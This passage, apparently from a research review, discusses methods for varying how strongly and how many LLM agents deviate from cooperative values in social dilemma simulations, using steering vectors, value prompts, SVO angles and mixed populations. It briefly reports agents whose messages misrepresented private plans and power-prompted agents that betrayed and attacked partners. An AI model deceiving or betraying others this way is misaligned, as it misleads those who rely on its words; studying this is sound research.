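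One random direction isn't enough for comparison when the effects vary this much. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) compared a learned direction with a single random one, which lowered the outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. The learned direction had a much larger effect, but the researchers acknowledge that one random direction can't represent all the others.

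Another useful control is a direction built in the same way from harmless material. In the Qwen3.5-27B study, steering with a direction derived from secure code produced no harmful responses on the 313 prompts, and every response was coherent. But the researchers did not set the two directions to the same length, so weaker steering could explain part of the difference.

A coherence threshold excludes settings that mainly make the model's output incoherent. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (Subbiah, Hall and McKeown, 2026) required an average coherence score of at least 75 out of 100, where earlier studies typically used 50. For each of 36 writing traits, the study tried whole-number coefficients from 1 to 5 at two layers, then searched around the best one in steps of 0.1. Some traits still failed to appear or came with incoherent text. For a simulation,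 it would be safer to apply the threshold to each response as well as to the average, because a set of responses with a good average can include some incoherent ones. The experimenter should also report how many responses fail at each strength, because excluding them changes the sample from one strength to the next.

A steered model can lose ability even when its text stays coherent. Raj therefore limited how much accuracy a steered model could lose on three tests of knowledge and reasoning. For four models and seven behaviours, he chose the coefficient with the largest effect that kept this loss within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. He then tested the same coefficient on new questions. A setting passed if it clearly changed the behaviour and stayed within the same limit on all three tests.

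| Permitted loss of accuracy | Settings that passed on new questions |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 76.8% |

Most of the settings chosen under the strictest limit failed on new questions. The changes in behaviour were much more consistent, with a correlation of 0.945 between the original and new questions. Some settings that passed still damaged abilities outside the three tests. An agent in a public goods game has to understand payoffs and do simple arithmetic, so its test should cover those skills. The Llama altruism study included a small check of this kind, in which its steering direction barely changed the model's answers to three number puzzles unrelated to sharing.

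### Prompts that do not respond

An average can also hide prompts on which steering does nothing or backfires. In a thesis, Braun examined why this happens more for some behaviours than for others, using 36 sets of two-option questions about a model's behaviour and personality. For each pair of training examples, Braun compared the difference in activations with the overall direction. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed the same way, and also when the two groups of examples overlapped less along the overall direction. If the differences point in many ways, their average may represent few of them well.

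Bas and Novak, however, found that the size of the gap between the two groups had almost no correlation with steering success across their 50 behaviours (r = −0.045). The two results don't necessarily conflict, because two groups can be far apart on average and still differ inconsistently from one pair to the next. An experimenter choosing between directions should therefore check how consistently the pairs differ rather than how large the average gap is.

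The effect of steering on a prompt may also depend on which answer the model already prefers. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) tested a fixed direction meant to favour correct answers in Gemma-3-4B. Steering favoured whichever answer the model initially gave the higher probability, even when that answer was wrong.

If the same happened in a social dilemma, the game could change how strong steering appears to be. Suppose that steering raises the chance of cooperation by 20 percentage points on prompts where the model already leans towards cooperating, and lowers it by 20 points where the model leans towards defecting. If the model leans towards cooperating on four-fifths of the prompts, steering raises cooperation by 12 points on average. If harsher payoffs reduce that share to half, the average effect is zero, even though steering still shifts the chance of cooperation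 by 20 points on every prompt.

A coefficient tuned on one kind of prompt may also be wrong for another. Subbiah and colleagues tuned their directions on short questions, and many traits became much weaker when the model wrote summaries or emails. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the prompt, and they suggest adjusting the coefficient for each one. In a comparison of games, the coefficient would then vary with the rules, so the experimenter would have to record it for every prompt. With a fixed coefficient, the experimenter can plot the change separately for each prompt and payoff version, which would show whether steering has stopped working or its effects cancel out.

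## Values injected by prompt, at different intensities

Writing a value into the prompt is the easiest way to change what an agent pursues, because it needs no training and no access to the model's activations. The nominal setting is the value's intensity, meaning how strongly the agent is instructed to hold it. The effect depends on how the model interprets the prompt, so the same words may create different dispositions in different models, and the rest of the prompt can strengthen or weaken those dispositions.

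### Six ways to state a degree

| Method | Example | What the setting can be |
|---|---|---|
| Named attitude | "You are greedy", "fair" or "selfless" | Ordered categories |
| Value description | "You greatly value power", with a sentence on what power means | Usually one level per value |
| Adverb | "You are slightly", "moderately" or "very selfish" | Ordered categories |
| Number on a scale | "Your SVO angle is 30°" | Continuous |
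| Payoff weight | "Count each point another player gains as half a point of your own" | Continuous, with an exact meaning |
| Record of past choices | "You kept 85 points and gave the other player 85" | Nearly continuous, in small steps |

Attitudes, descriptions and adverbs give an ordinal scale at best, and some adverbs, such as "quite" and "fairly", have no agreed order. A number can take any value, but a model may treat 30° and 35° as the same instruction. Records of choices can also vary finely, with 531,441 (9⁶) possible on the SVO slider test, but the model has to infer the preference behind them.

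A payoff weight has the clearest meaning because it predicts specific choices. If the prompt tells the agent to count each unit the others gain as w units of its own, w is the altruism level γ in the reward formulas. In the four-player pool with a multiplier of 1.6, an agent that follows the instruction exactly contributes nothing when w is below 0.5 and everything when it is above.

Suppose instead that a language model's contributions rise smoothly as w goes from 0 to 1. The response curve would look well graded, but the model would be treating the weight as a hint about how generous to be rather than calculating with it. A smooth curve can therefore be a sign that the agent has misapplied its instructions, at least in a game where the correct response is a jump.

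The GPT-4o agent fine-tuned towards κ = 0.5 was also given that value in its prompt, so its behavior doesn't show how a model responds to such a number in the prompt alone.

### Greedy, fair and selfless agents

Telling an agent that it has a named attitude can shift its behavior in the intended direction, but by less than the experimenter expects. *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (Yadav, Lan and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that were told they were greedy, fair or selfless and then bargained over $10. One agent proposed a split and the other accepted or rejected it. After a rejection, the proposer could try again, for up to five rounds, and both got nothing if they never agreed. The study covered six models and 2,700 games.

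The researchers used earlier experiments on people to set an expected range of opening demands for each attitude. A greedy proposer was expected to ask for at least 70% of the money, a fair one for 50% and a selfless one for at most 30%. The agents usually picked a strategy that matched their attitude. Greedy agents chose a greedy opening in 896 of 899 cases, fair agents a fair one in 848 of 900 and selfless agents a generous one in 740 of 899.

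Agents split the money more moderately than their labels suggested. Greedy proposers ended up with 60–64% on average, below the 70% norm that Yadav and colleagues used for comparison. This comparison is a little unfair because the norm describes opening demands, and a proposer may lower its demand after a rejection. The opening offers are better evidence, and they also show a shortfall. Greedy and selfless agents missed their expected ranges by about $0.60 more than fair agents missed an even split.

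Yadav and colleagues suggest that training models to be cooperative makes them act out selfish or selfless roles less fully, but they did not test models without that training. A simpler explanation is that "greedy" doesn't specify an amount. A proposer that wants as much money as possible has a reason not to ask for so much that the other side refuses, so 62% may be a sensible reading of the word. The 70% norm is the researchers' own rule of thumb.

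The same three words also had different effects in different models. Averaged over the attitudes, GPT-4o's opening offers were $0.49 closer to the expected range than those of a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model, while Llama 3.1 8B's were $0.21 further away. The $0.70 difference between GPT-4o and Llama is as large as the shortfall.

The experiment gives a little evidence about the amounts agents associate with different adverbs. Agents labelled each offer on a list that ran from "very greedy" to "very generous". When selfless agents called their opening offer "very generous", it was about $1 closer to the expected range than when they called it "generous", a difference of roughly a tenth of the pot. The agents chose these labels themselves, and an instruction to be very generous might have a different effect. Asking a model what amount it associates with each adverb would still be an easy way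 to space out the levels before an experiment.

### Describing a value

A prompt can also describe a value instead of naming an attitude. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, which include power, achievement, tradition and benevolence. Schwartz arranges them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Each prompt asked the model to imagine being a person with one dominant value. The prompt for power described someone who "greatly values power" and wants status, resources and control over people.

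The researchers then gave seven models psychological questionnaires and compared the links between values and behaviour with those found in people. These links matched best in a task that involves choosing between money for oneself and giving to charity, with an average correlation of 0.78. On a questionnaire about helping and sharing, the average was only 0.39, and the correlation for Llama 3 8B was slightly below zero.

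Prompting for one value also changed others. In Qwen3-235B, prompts for power and achievement produced roughly the opposite pattern of answers from prompts for benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of all people). This resembles human values, but it means that increasing an agent's desire for power probably also reduces its concern for others, so a change in cooperation could come from either.

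Yehudai and colleagues varied which value the model held and kept the strength the same. Their scores also could not calibrate a scale of strengths, because the correlation compares patterns and would not change if every link between a value and a behaviour were twice as strong in the model as in people.

### SVO angles in the Port of Mars

Numerical prompts can vary an agent's values in finer steps. Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, wrote social value orientation (SVO) angles into the prompts of agents playing Port of Mars, a game about a settlement on another planet. The settlement's health starts at 100 and drops by 25 each round. Each of the five players has ten coins a round. A coin spent on health restores one point of it, so the players would have to spend an average of five coins each per round to offset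 the regular loss. The remaining coins buy resources that help the player score points. If health reaches zero, everyone loses. Otherwise, the player with the highest score wins.

The prompt explained what an SVO angle is and assigned one to each player. Every group had one player at each of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°. All the players were copies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model now well behind the frontier.

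| Measure | −15° player | 60° player |
|---|---|---|
| Coins spent on health per round | 3 | 7 |
| Final points | 10 | 4 |
| Use of "dirty cards" when available | 60% | 20% |

Dirty cards give the player points but harm the settlement's health. Players used them less at 60° than at −15°, but use did not fall steadily in between. Spending on health followed the angles more closely. Slumbers and colleagues point out that a generous player can make up for a dirty card by spending more on health. Whether the prompted values appear to change behaviour by degrees can therefore depend on which behaviour the experimenter measures.

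It is also unclear whether the agents responded to the number. The prompts for the planning discussion listed the four SVO categories and their boundaries, which make the −15° player competitive, the 0° and 15° players individualists, the 30° player prosocial and the 60° player altruistic. Only 0° and 15° share a category, so only a comparison between them could show an effect of the number beyond the category. The prompt for spending on health also contained sample answers, including ones that spent 1, 2, 4 and 8 coins, which may have pulled the agents' choices into that range.

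The gap between 3 and 7 coins may partly reflect the fixed make-up of the groups. When the −15° player spends little, someone else has to spend more or the settlement fails. Groups of identical agents might show a flatter curve.

The study also gave some players named traits, which don't fit on the same scale as the angles. Players described with words such as "selfish" and "Machiavellian" spent about 8 coins on health over a whole game, compared with roughly 27 for the −15° player (3 a round for nine rounds), which makes them more selfish by that measure. But they used dirty cards only 25% of the time, compared with 60% for the −15° player, which suggests the opposite order. The comparison is rough because the groups may have differed in other ways, and an early collapse would lower a player's total spending.

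The agents' messages were a poor guide to their actions. In one game, the −15° player was the leader and told the others that the settlement's health came first, but its private plan for the round was to contribute as little as possible. A manipulation check that scored only its messages would have rated this agent as cooperative.

Removing the planning discussion from the rules also led players at every angle to spend less on health, although the drop was not statistically significant at 15° and 30°. The share of settlements that survived fell from 81% to 71%.

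### SVO profiles in the Centipede Game

*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* tested many more levels, giving eight language models each of 56 SVO profiles from people who had played the Centipede Game.

In this game, two players take turns with a shared pot that starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each turn. On each turn, the player can pass or take 75% of the pot, which ends the game and leaves the rest to the other player. The study used two versions, which differ only in what happens if the player on the sixth turn passes. Both players then get nothing in the zero-end game and 140 points each in the fair-end game. Taking on the sixth turn gives that player 180 points, so a selfish player would take in either version. A selfish opponent who foresees this would take on the fifth turn, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier turn. The first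 player, if both are selfish, would therefore take on the first turn, getting 30 points and leaving 10.

The researchers described each turn to the models separately instead of having them play against each other. They turned off the models' reasoning and used the first word of each answer to get the probability of taking. Without an SVO profile, the models' play was extreme. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 31B took on almost every turn, while GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game. GPT-5.4, released less than six months after GPT-5.1, took from the third turn on.

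With the profiles, the models' choices came closer to those of the 326 people in the original experiment. The researchers averaged each model's choices over the 56 profiles, weighted by how common each profile was, and measured the average gap between the model's probability of taking and the human rate.

| | Fair-end game | Zero-end game |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without profiles | 0.46 | 0.32 |
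| Average error with profiles | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Average reduction per model | 36% | 25% |
| Models that beat a random player | 5 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

The random player takes with 50% probability on every turn. It came closer to human play in the zero-end game than six of the eight models, even after those models received the profiles. Part of the improvement may therefore come from less extreme play. If a model starts out taking every time, almost anything that moves its choices towards the middle reduces the error.

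Models also did not need to understand the game to match the average person's behavior closely. GPT-5.4 Mini came closest to people in the fair-end game, with an error of about 0.1. Yet it passed the full comprehension test less than 23% of the time and almost always failed a question about how many points a player would receive, as did GPT-5.4 Nano. Most of the other models passed the test more than 97% of the time.

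### How play changed with the SVO score

To measure the effect of the score, the researchers fitted a logistic curve for each turn, using all the models together:

probability of taking = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × SVO score))

A negative b means that more prosocial agents take less often, and b was negative on 11 of the 12 turns. The exception was the last turn of the zero-end game, where passing leaves both players with nothing, so a prosocial player has even more reason to take.

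Two common scores among the human participants were 8° and 37°. The fitted curves give these probabilities of taking:

| Turn | Zero-end, 8° | Zero-end, 37° | Fair-end, 8° | Fair-end, 37° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 14% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 55% | 36% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 74% | 50% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 64% | 58% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 85% | 76% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 54% | 33% |

The same difference in score has very different effects across the table. It lowers the chance of taking by 35 percentage points on the third turn of the fair-end game, but by only 6 on the fourth turn of the zero-end game. These effects add up over a game. If two players follow the fair-end curves, they have about a 0.6% chance of reaching the equal split when both score 8° and about a 10% chance when both score 37°.

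The last turn of the fair-end game shows whether the models apply the preference exactly, because the player has no later moves to predict. By passing, that player gives up 40 points and the other gains 80. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of the two payoffs passes if its angle in the reward formula is above 26.6°. Such an agent would always take at a slider score of 8° and always pass above about 37°, but the models' average probability of taking fell only from 54% to 33%. They seem to have used the profile as a general indication of generosity.

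On the last turn of the zero-end game, neither a selfish nor a generous player has any reason to pass. The models still assign a 7–10% probability to passing, which gives a rough idea of how much of their behaviour is error.

The smooth curves don't show that individual models respond smoothly, because a logistic curve is smooth by construction and can only rise or only fall. Combining models also hides jumps. If each of the eight models switched abruptly from taking to passing at a different score, the combined data would still decline gradually. The curves fitted to each model separately have the same built-in shape. The raw probabilities for all 56 profiles would be a better test.

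### Which part of the prompt the model follows

The prompts in the Centipede study stated the degree of prosociality in three ways at once: the six choices from the slider test, the score in degrees and the category name, such as "prosocial". They also included an instruction that the model must act in line with those choices. The study therefore can't show whether the models inferred a preference from the choices, used the score or followed the category name.

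If a model follows only the label, an experimenter could grade its behavior in at most four steps, however many profiles the prompts supplied. Its play would jump at 22.45°, the boundary between individualist and prosocial, and stay flat on either side. To test this, an experimenter could give each part of the prompt alone, or combine generous choices with a low score and see which one the model follows.

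Yehudai and colleagues ran a similar comparison for Schwartz's values, giving models a description of the value, a filled-in questionnaire from someone who holds it, or both. The scores below show how closely the links between values and behaviour matched the human pattern, as correlations multiplied by 100.

| Model | Description | Questionnaire | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 65.6 | 67.6 | 67.9 |
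| Llama 3 70B | 62.9 | 61.2 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-235B | 56.4 | 16.8 | 41.2 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 61.8 | 18.2 | 55.7 |
| Average of seven models | 59.0 | 41.5 | 55.6 |

GPT-OSS-120B did about equally well with the description or the questionnaire. Qwen3-235B could use the description but benefited little from the questionnaire, and adding the questionnaire to the description made its results worse. If models also differ in how they use SVO profiles, some models in the Centipede study may have relied on the past choices and others on the label, and an average over the models would mix the two.

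When models took the slider test without a stated profile, their scores did not explain how they played the Centipede Game by default. The scores were also unstable. Reversing the order of the nine options tended to lower them, and GPT-5.4 changed from self-interested to prosocial when prompted to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. The test is therefore a doubtful way to check whether a prompt has given an agent the intended values, even though including test results in a model's prompt can change its play.

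### When more intensity does not mean more effect

A stronger prompt may also have a weaker effect or the opposite effect. The evidence so far comes from survey answers. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 106 models 242 questions from the World Values Survey, an international opinion study. Before each question, they described a situation in which the respondent faced economic pressure, pressure from social norms, danger to the community and pressure from a social hierarchy, each at one of five levels. They then converted the answers into scores for Schwartz's ten values.

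A straight line described the results less well than a curve of this form, where p is the level of pressure from 0 to 1:

size of the change in a value = a × p − b × p²

As pressure rises, the first term increases the change and the second reduces it. With a = 1 and b = 0.8, for instance, the change is 0.20 at p = 0.25, about 0.31 at p = 0.625 and back to 0.20 at p = 1. An experimenter who compared only p = 0.25 with p = 1 would conclude that pressure makes no difference.

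The curve increased the share of variation explained by between 0.06 and 0.43, depending on the value. An extra term always improves the fit somewhat, so the smallest gains mean little. At high pressure, the fitted response of achievement, hedonism and stimulation turned clearly negative, which suggests that more pressure at that point suppressed those values.

Zhang and colleagues varied the pressure in a described situation rather than the strength of an instructed value, and measured opinions rather than moves in a game. Their result is a reason to check for reversals when varying intensity in a social dilemma, but it doesn't show that reversals occur there.

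The effect of pressure also depended on whether the model reasoned before it answered. Step-by-step reasoning reduced the models' overall sensitivity to the situation by about 12% but increased their sensitivity to danger by 13%. An intensity scale calibrated with reasoning turned off, as in the Centipede study, may not hold for agents that reason.

Some values were also easier to change by prompt than others. Prompting shifted Qwen2.5-7B's score by at most 0.52 for benevolence and 0.19 for tradition. In another test, a prompt raised the same model's power score from 0.44 to the target of 0.85. This conflicts with the paper's main table, which lists power as a value that needs further training in this model.

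### When the format matters more than the value

Small changes in presentation can have a larger effect than any step in intensity. Ye and colleagues found a 76-point gap in GPT-5.2's cooperation between versions of a character description that all told the agent to maximise its payoff.

In their games against simple programs, changing the format of the character description could move an agent from full cooperation to full defection, even with the same value at the same strength. Against a program that always cooperates, an agent earns 3 points a round by cooperating and 5 by defecting. GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points more per round when its description was a table than when it was plain prose. This is the largest difference the game allows, so the agent must have defected in essentially every round with the table and cooperated in essentially every round with the prose. With a bulleted list,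 it earned 1.46 points less per round than with the table, so it defected about 27% of the time.

Defecting earns the most against this program, so the agent with the table was following its instruction, unlike the agent with the prose. Format can act as a separate intensity setting by changing how fully the agent acts on its assigned value.

The format barely affected DeepSeek-V3.2, but in games between two copies of the same model, it changed cooperation by about 77 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The way the prompt presented earlier rounds mattered much less, usually changing cooperation by under 10 points.

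The effect of the game's description fell between these two. Cooperation rose when the prompt called the two moves "cooperate fairly" and "exploit" instead of using the standard terms, although the payoffs stayed the same. This is a particular problem for experiments that compare the effect of values with the effect of rules, because moral language in the rules also acts as an instruction about what to value.

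By comparison, the effects of intensity can be small. In the Centipede study, a 10° difference in SVO score changed the average chance of taking by at most 2 to 13 percentage points, depending on the turn and excluding the one turn where the effect reversed. The games and models differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, if an experimenter writes a separate prompt for each level and the prompts also differ in layout or phrasing, those differences could easily produce an effect of that size.

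### Several wordings at every level

Suppose that a one-step increase in stated selfishness really lowers cooperation by 10 percentage points, and that cooperation rates vary across wordings of the same level with a standard deviation of 20 points, which is small compared with the gaps in GPT-5.2. With one wording per level, two neighbouring levels would appear in the wrong order about 36% of the time, even with unlimited runs. The experimenter might then report a reversal caused only by the choice of wording.

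The uncertainty in a level's average has two sources:

variance of the average = W² / m + R² / (m × r)

W is the standard deviation between wordings, R is the standard deviation between runs of one wording, m is the number of wordings, and r is the number of runs per wording. Extra runs reduce only the second term, so the experimenter needs more wordings to reduce the first. If W is 20 points and each wording has plenty of runs, the experimenter would need about 63 wordings per level to detect the 10-point step with 80% power at the 5% significance level.

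Using the same templates at every level takes far fewer templates. The experimenter writes the prompt in several formats, such as prose, a list and a table, and changes only the word or number that states the intensity. Each template then gives its own estimate of the step, and any effect that a format has equally at every level cancels out, leaving only the variation in the step between templates. If that variation has a standard deviation of 10 points, about ten templates are enough to detect a 10-point step. Each template counts as one observation, however many games the agents play with it, for the same reason that repeated rounds of one game don't count as separate runs.

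Comparing templates also shows whether the lever has a graded effect within individual templates or only on average. If cooperation falls as stated selfishness increases in nine of ten templates, the lever mostly works. If it falls in six and rises in four, the average is a poor guide to the next experiment. Some templates may leave no room for an effect, as with the plain-prose version of GPT-5.2, which already cooperated fully with the cooperative program.

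The words for intensity need variants too. "Slightly", "a little" and "somewhat" could all describe one level, but a model may treat "somewhat selfish" as stronger than another writer's "moderately selfish". The experimenter can test the phrases on separate copies of the model, using simple decisions about dividing money, and drop those that overlap with a neighbouring level. Numbers also need variants and tests. A prompt can give the same strength as 3 out of 10 or 30 out of 100, or reverse the scale so that high numbers mean generosity instead of selfishness. If the agent's choices change with the notation, it is not responding to the stated strength alone.

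All this has to be repeated for each model. Ten templates might be more than DeepSeek-V3.2 needs and too few for Claude Haiku 4.5, and phrases that one model distinguishes may have the same effect on another.

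## How strongly each agent deviates and how many agents do

A population can become more misaligned because every agent deviates further or because more agents deviate. Intensity is how far a single agent deviates, whichever lever the experimenter uses, and prevalence is the share of agents the experimenter applies it to. Prevalence is often easier to vary, because mixing selfish and cooperative agents takes only two working settings of a lever, while grading intensity takes several. But ten half-selfish agents may behave quite differently from five selfish and five cooperative ones.

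### The same average, different outcomes

In the four-player public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6, an agent that learns from a weighted reward contributes only if s, the weight on its own payoff, is below 0.4.

| s of the four agents | Average s | Contributors | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.50 | 2 | 1.30 |
| 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.95 | 0.50 | 3 | 1.45 |
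| 0.35, 0.35, 0.35, 0.35 | 0.35 | 4 | 1.60 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.35 | 2 | 1.30 |

The first three populations have the same average selfishness but zero, two and three contributors. When the average is on the selfish side of the switch point, spreading out the agents' selfishness increases the number of contributors because some agents end up on the cooperative side. When the average is on the cooperative side, as in the last two rows, it can only reduce the number of contributors.

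The way the experimenter implements the weights matters too. If the agents literally hand over part of their rewards, what an agent receives depends on the other agents' settings as well as its own. In the second population, an agent with s = 0.3 keeps 30% of its own reward and receives a third of whatever each of the others gives away. Contributing changes its income by

0.3 × (−0.6) + 0.4 × (0.7 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 3 ≈ −0.007

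All four agents therefore keep their units. The same four values of s produce two contributors under one implementation and none under the other.

### Half-altruists or half the players

Chen and colleagues also studied mixed populations in congestion games where each player picks one facility from a common list. If a share α of the players are full altruists and the rest are completely selfish, the total cost of the worst equilibrium is at most (4 − 2α) / (3 − α) times the optimum. The table compares this bound with the one for uniform altruism, 4 / (3 + γ).

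| Average altruism | Everyone at this level | Full altruists and selfish players |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 0.25 | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.20 |
| 0.75 | 1.07 | 1.11 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The proof for mixed populations separates facilities that at least one altruist uses from those that only selfish players use. Some optimal arrangement puts at least as many players on each facility in the first group as already use it, so only the selfish-only facilities can be overcrowded. As the share of altruists grows, these facilities can account for less of the total cost.

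The upper limit for mixed populations holds only if costs rise linearly with the number of users, players don't randomise and every player is either fully altruistic or fully selfish. It may also be higher than their actual worst case, whereas the formula for uniform altruism is exact. The table therefore doesn't prove that mixed populations do worse, even in the worst case.

In some games, a mix of full altruists and selfish agents can do better than agents who are all partly altruistic. Suppose four drivers choose between a road that takes as many minutes as it has drivers and one that always takes four minutes. Their total travel time is lowest, at 12 minutes, when two take each road. Selfish drivers may all take the first road, for a total of 16, because none would save time by switching alone. If all four have an altruism level of 0.5, the worst equilibrium has three drivers on the first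 road and a total of 13. With two full altruists and two selfish drivers, in the only equilibrium the altruists take the four-minute road and the total is 12.

For linear congestion games in general, Chen and colleagues prove an upper bound that depends only on the highest and lowest altruism levels, not on prevalence. The bound is 7 for any mixture of full altruists and selfish players, compared with 2.8 when everyone has an altruism level of 0.5. The true worst case for mixtures may be lower.

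### Changing the share of deviant agents in CIVA

*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses CIVA, a simulated community in which language-model agents have to work to survive. The main runs start with 25 copies of GPT-4o and three factories. Each agent begins with enough resources for about a week and uses about one unit a day. A factory's output depends on how many agents work there, and the workers share it equally. Agents can also send messages, explore, give resources away, create new residents, merge factories or attack one another. A successful attack kills the victim and transfers its resources to the attacker.

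The environment is designed to be harsh. According to the published formula, 25 agents divided evenly among the factories would produce about 17 units a day but need about 25. A single merged factory would produce almost enough for everyone.

The researchers used prompts to add or remove each of Schwartz's ten values. Removing a value means telling the agent to reject it. For example, the prompt tells an agent without benevolence to be indifferent to others' needs and to pursue its own advantage. The main outcome is the average population over the run divided by the starting population. A community that keeps all its members scores 1, and one that grows can score more.

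When every agent had the same prompt, removing benevolence or security quickly led to collapse, and adding power kept the population low. Removing tradition produced a brief boom. Zhang and colleagues then varied the share of agents affected, giving each agent a 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% chance of receiving the prompt. They tested benevolence, tradition and power, and reported abrupt changes in survival near 25% when benevolence was removed and near 75% when power was added.

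These thresholds are uncertain. For the sweep, the researchers used 15 agents instead of 25 and ran each level three times. With three runs per level, they could reliably detect only differences of about 2.3 standard deviations or more, according to the formula for comparing two averages, and the formula understates that minimum when there are so few runs. If individual runs tend either to survive or to collapse, a single run that ends differently can move a level's average by a third of the gap between those outcomes, which could look like a tipping point.

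The number of changed agents probably varied as well. If the program draws each agent's prompt independently, a 25% chance gives 3.75 changed agents on average, with a standard deviation of about 1.7. Some runs at 25% would then have had as many changed agents as some runs at 50%. The levels are also 25 points apart, which is too far apart to locate a threshold precisely.

The paper's own descriptions also differ. In the appendix, the abrupt changes for benevolence and tradition occur near 50%. For power, survival approaches zero at around 50%, so it could fall only slightly further near 75%.

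Better evidence of tipping comes from a separate experiment that fixed prevalence at 50% and varied the starting population from 3 to 33. The researchers used daily population changes to estimate a high level to which communities tend to return and a lower one below which they tend to collapse. The gap between the two was 19.0 agents without value prompts and 5.4 when half the agents rejected benevolence. Such a community could therefore survive or collapse at the same prevalence, depending on its starting size or a series of early deaths.

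### What CIVA's value check measured

The sweep varied the share of agents that deviated but kept each agent's deviation near the maximum. On a questionnaire scored from 1 to 6, the prompt that removed benevolence lowered GPT-4o's benevolence score from 5.48 to 1.21, and the prompt that added power raised its power score from 3.19 to 5.97. These shifts cover 85% and 56% of the scale's range. Because the two prompts changed the agents by different amounts, thresholds of 25% for benevolence and 75% for power don't show that benevolence matters three times as much.

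A second questionnaire gave the same shift for benevolence but only 0.23 for power, because GPT-4o already scored 7.1 out of 10 without the prompt. The effective setting for power is therefore uncertain by more than a factor of two.

Both questionnaires measure the model's stated values, not its choices when it divides resources or decides whether to attack. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 to count behaviours in the simulation logs, and added power was strongly correlated with betrayal and deception (0.87 for each). In one case, an agent proposed a joint attack to another agent and then attacked that agent instead. But these counts come from the same runs as the outcome, so they can't replace a separate check.

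Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison for benevolence with 100 agents and found an effect in the same direction. They saw similar patterns with another model, Mistral Medium 3, but warn that the exact thresholds depend on the model.

More altruists can improve or worsen the outcome, depending also on how scarce resources are. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025) compared groups that were all altruistic, all selfish or half and half. In simulations with rule-based agents, altruistic groups did better in harsh environments and selfish groups did better in rich ones. In rich environments, smaller language models also often survived longer when they started out selfish, while altruistic groups sometimes harvested too little and starved.

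### Populations whose make-up changes

The share of deviating agents may also change during a run if successful agents spread. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each population had 12 players, and each pair played 1,000 rounds. The simulation then replaced a randomly chosen player with a copy of a player selected with a preference for high payoffs. This continued until all the players had the same attitude.

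If attitudes made no difference to payoffs, each attitude would take over with a probability equal to its starting share. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that ended with only aggressive players. "Revised" strategies are those the model criticised and rewrote.

| Strategies | 4 of 12 start aggressive | 8 of 12 start aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| No advantage for any attitude | 33% | 67% |
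| ChatGPT-4o, first draft | 14% | 66% |
| ChatGPT-4o, revised | 19% | 49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, first draft | 4% | 36% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, revised | 16% | 50% |

The first row for ChatGPT-4o shows that the clear disadvantage of aggression disappears as the starting share of aggressive players rises. This happens because the gap in average payoffs closes. With four aggressive players, an aggressive player earns about 2.08 points per round and a cooperative one 2.47. With eight, both earn about 1.94, because cooperative players mostly play against opponents who exploit them.

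Intensity also affected how aggression spread. Revising ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies made them cooperate more. Claude's revised versions also did less harm to a cooperative opponent, whose payoff rose from 1.41 to 2.10 points per round. They took over from both starting shares more often than the first drafts did. A less intense deviation can therefore become more prevalent because it provokes less retaliation. An experimenter who set prevalence once and measured it only at the end could mistake this for a direct effect of intensity.

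Willis and colleagues checked the strategies by counting the moves they played. ChatGPT-4o's first-draft aggressive strategies cooperated 26–30% of the time, depending on the opponent. Its cooperative and neutral strategies both cooperated 99–100% of the time with one another, so the three attitudes produced only two distinct levels of cooperation.

Aggressive attitudes also took over more often in most of the populations when each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, perhaps because players could no longer tell exploitation from accident. In the 2026 experiment with selfish and collective users, Willis and colleagues found that when successful strategies could spread, selfish ones dominated groups of 64 in all three games. In groups of four, competition between groups preserved more cooperation in two of the games.

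### One agent that changes the others

Agents can also change one another's behaviour without copying. *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two teams. The five members of each team discuss each move and then decide by majority vote. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on persuasive arguments for cooperation that a larger model had written, then placed this "seed" agent among unmodified copies of Qwen3-14B.

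| Seeds in a team of five | Team cooperates | Team cooperates when seeds can't argue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | – |
| 1 | 62% | 38% |
| 2 | 82% | 44% |
| 3 | 89% | 50% |
| 4 | 98% | 50% |

The first seed raised cooperation by 37 points, more than any later seed. Its nominal prevalence was 20%, but the share of agents supporting cooperation was evidently higher, since one vote is not a majority in a team of five.

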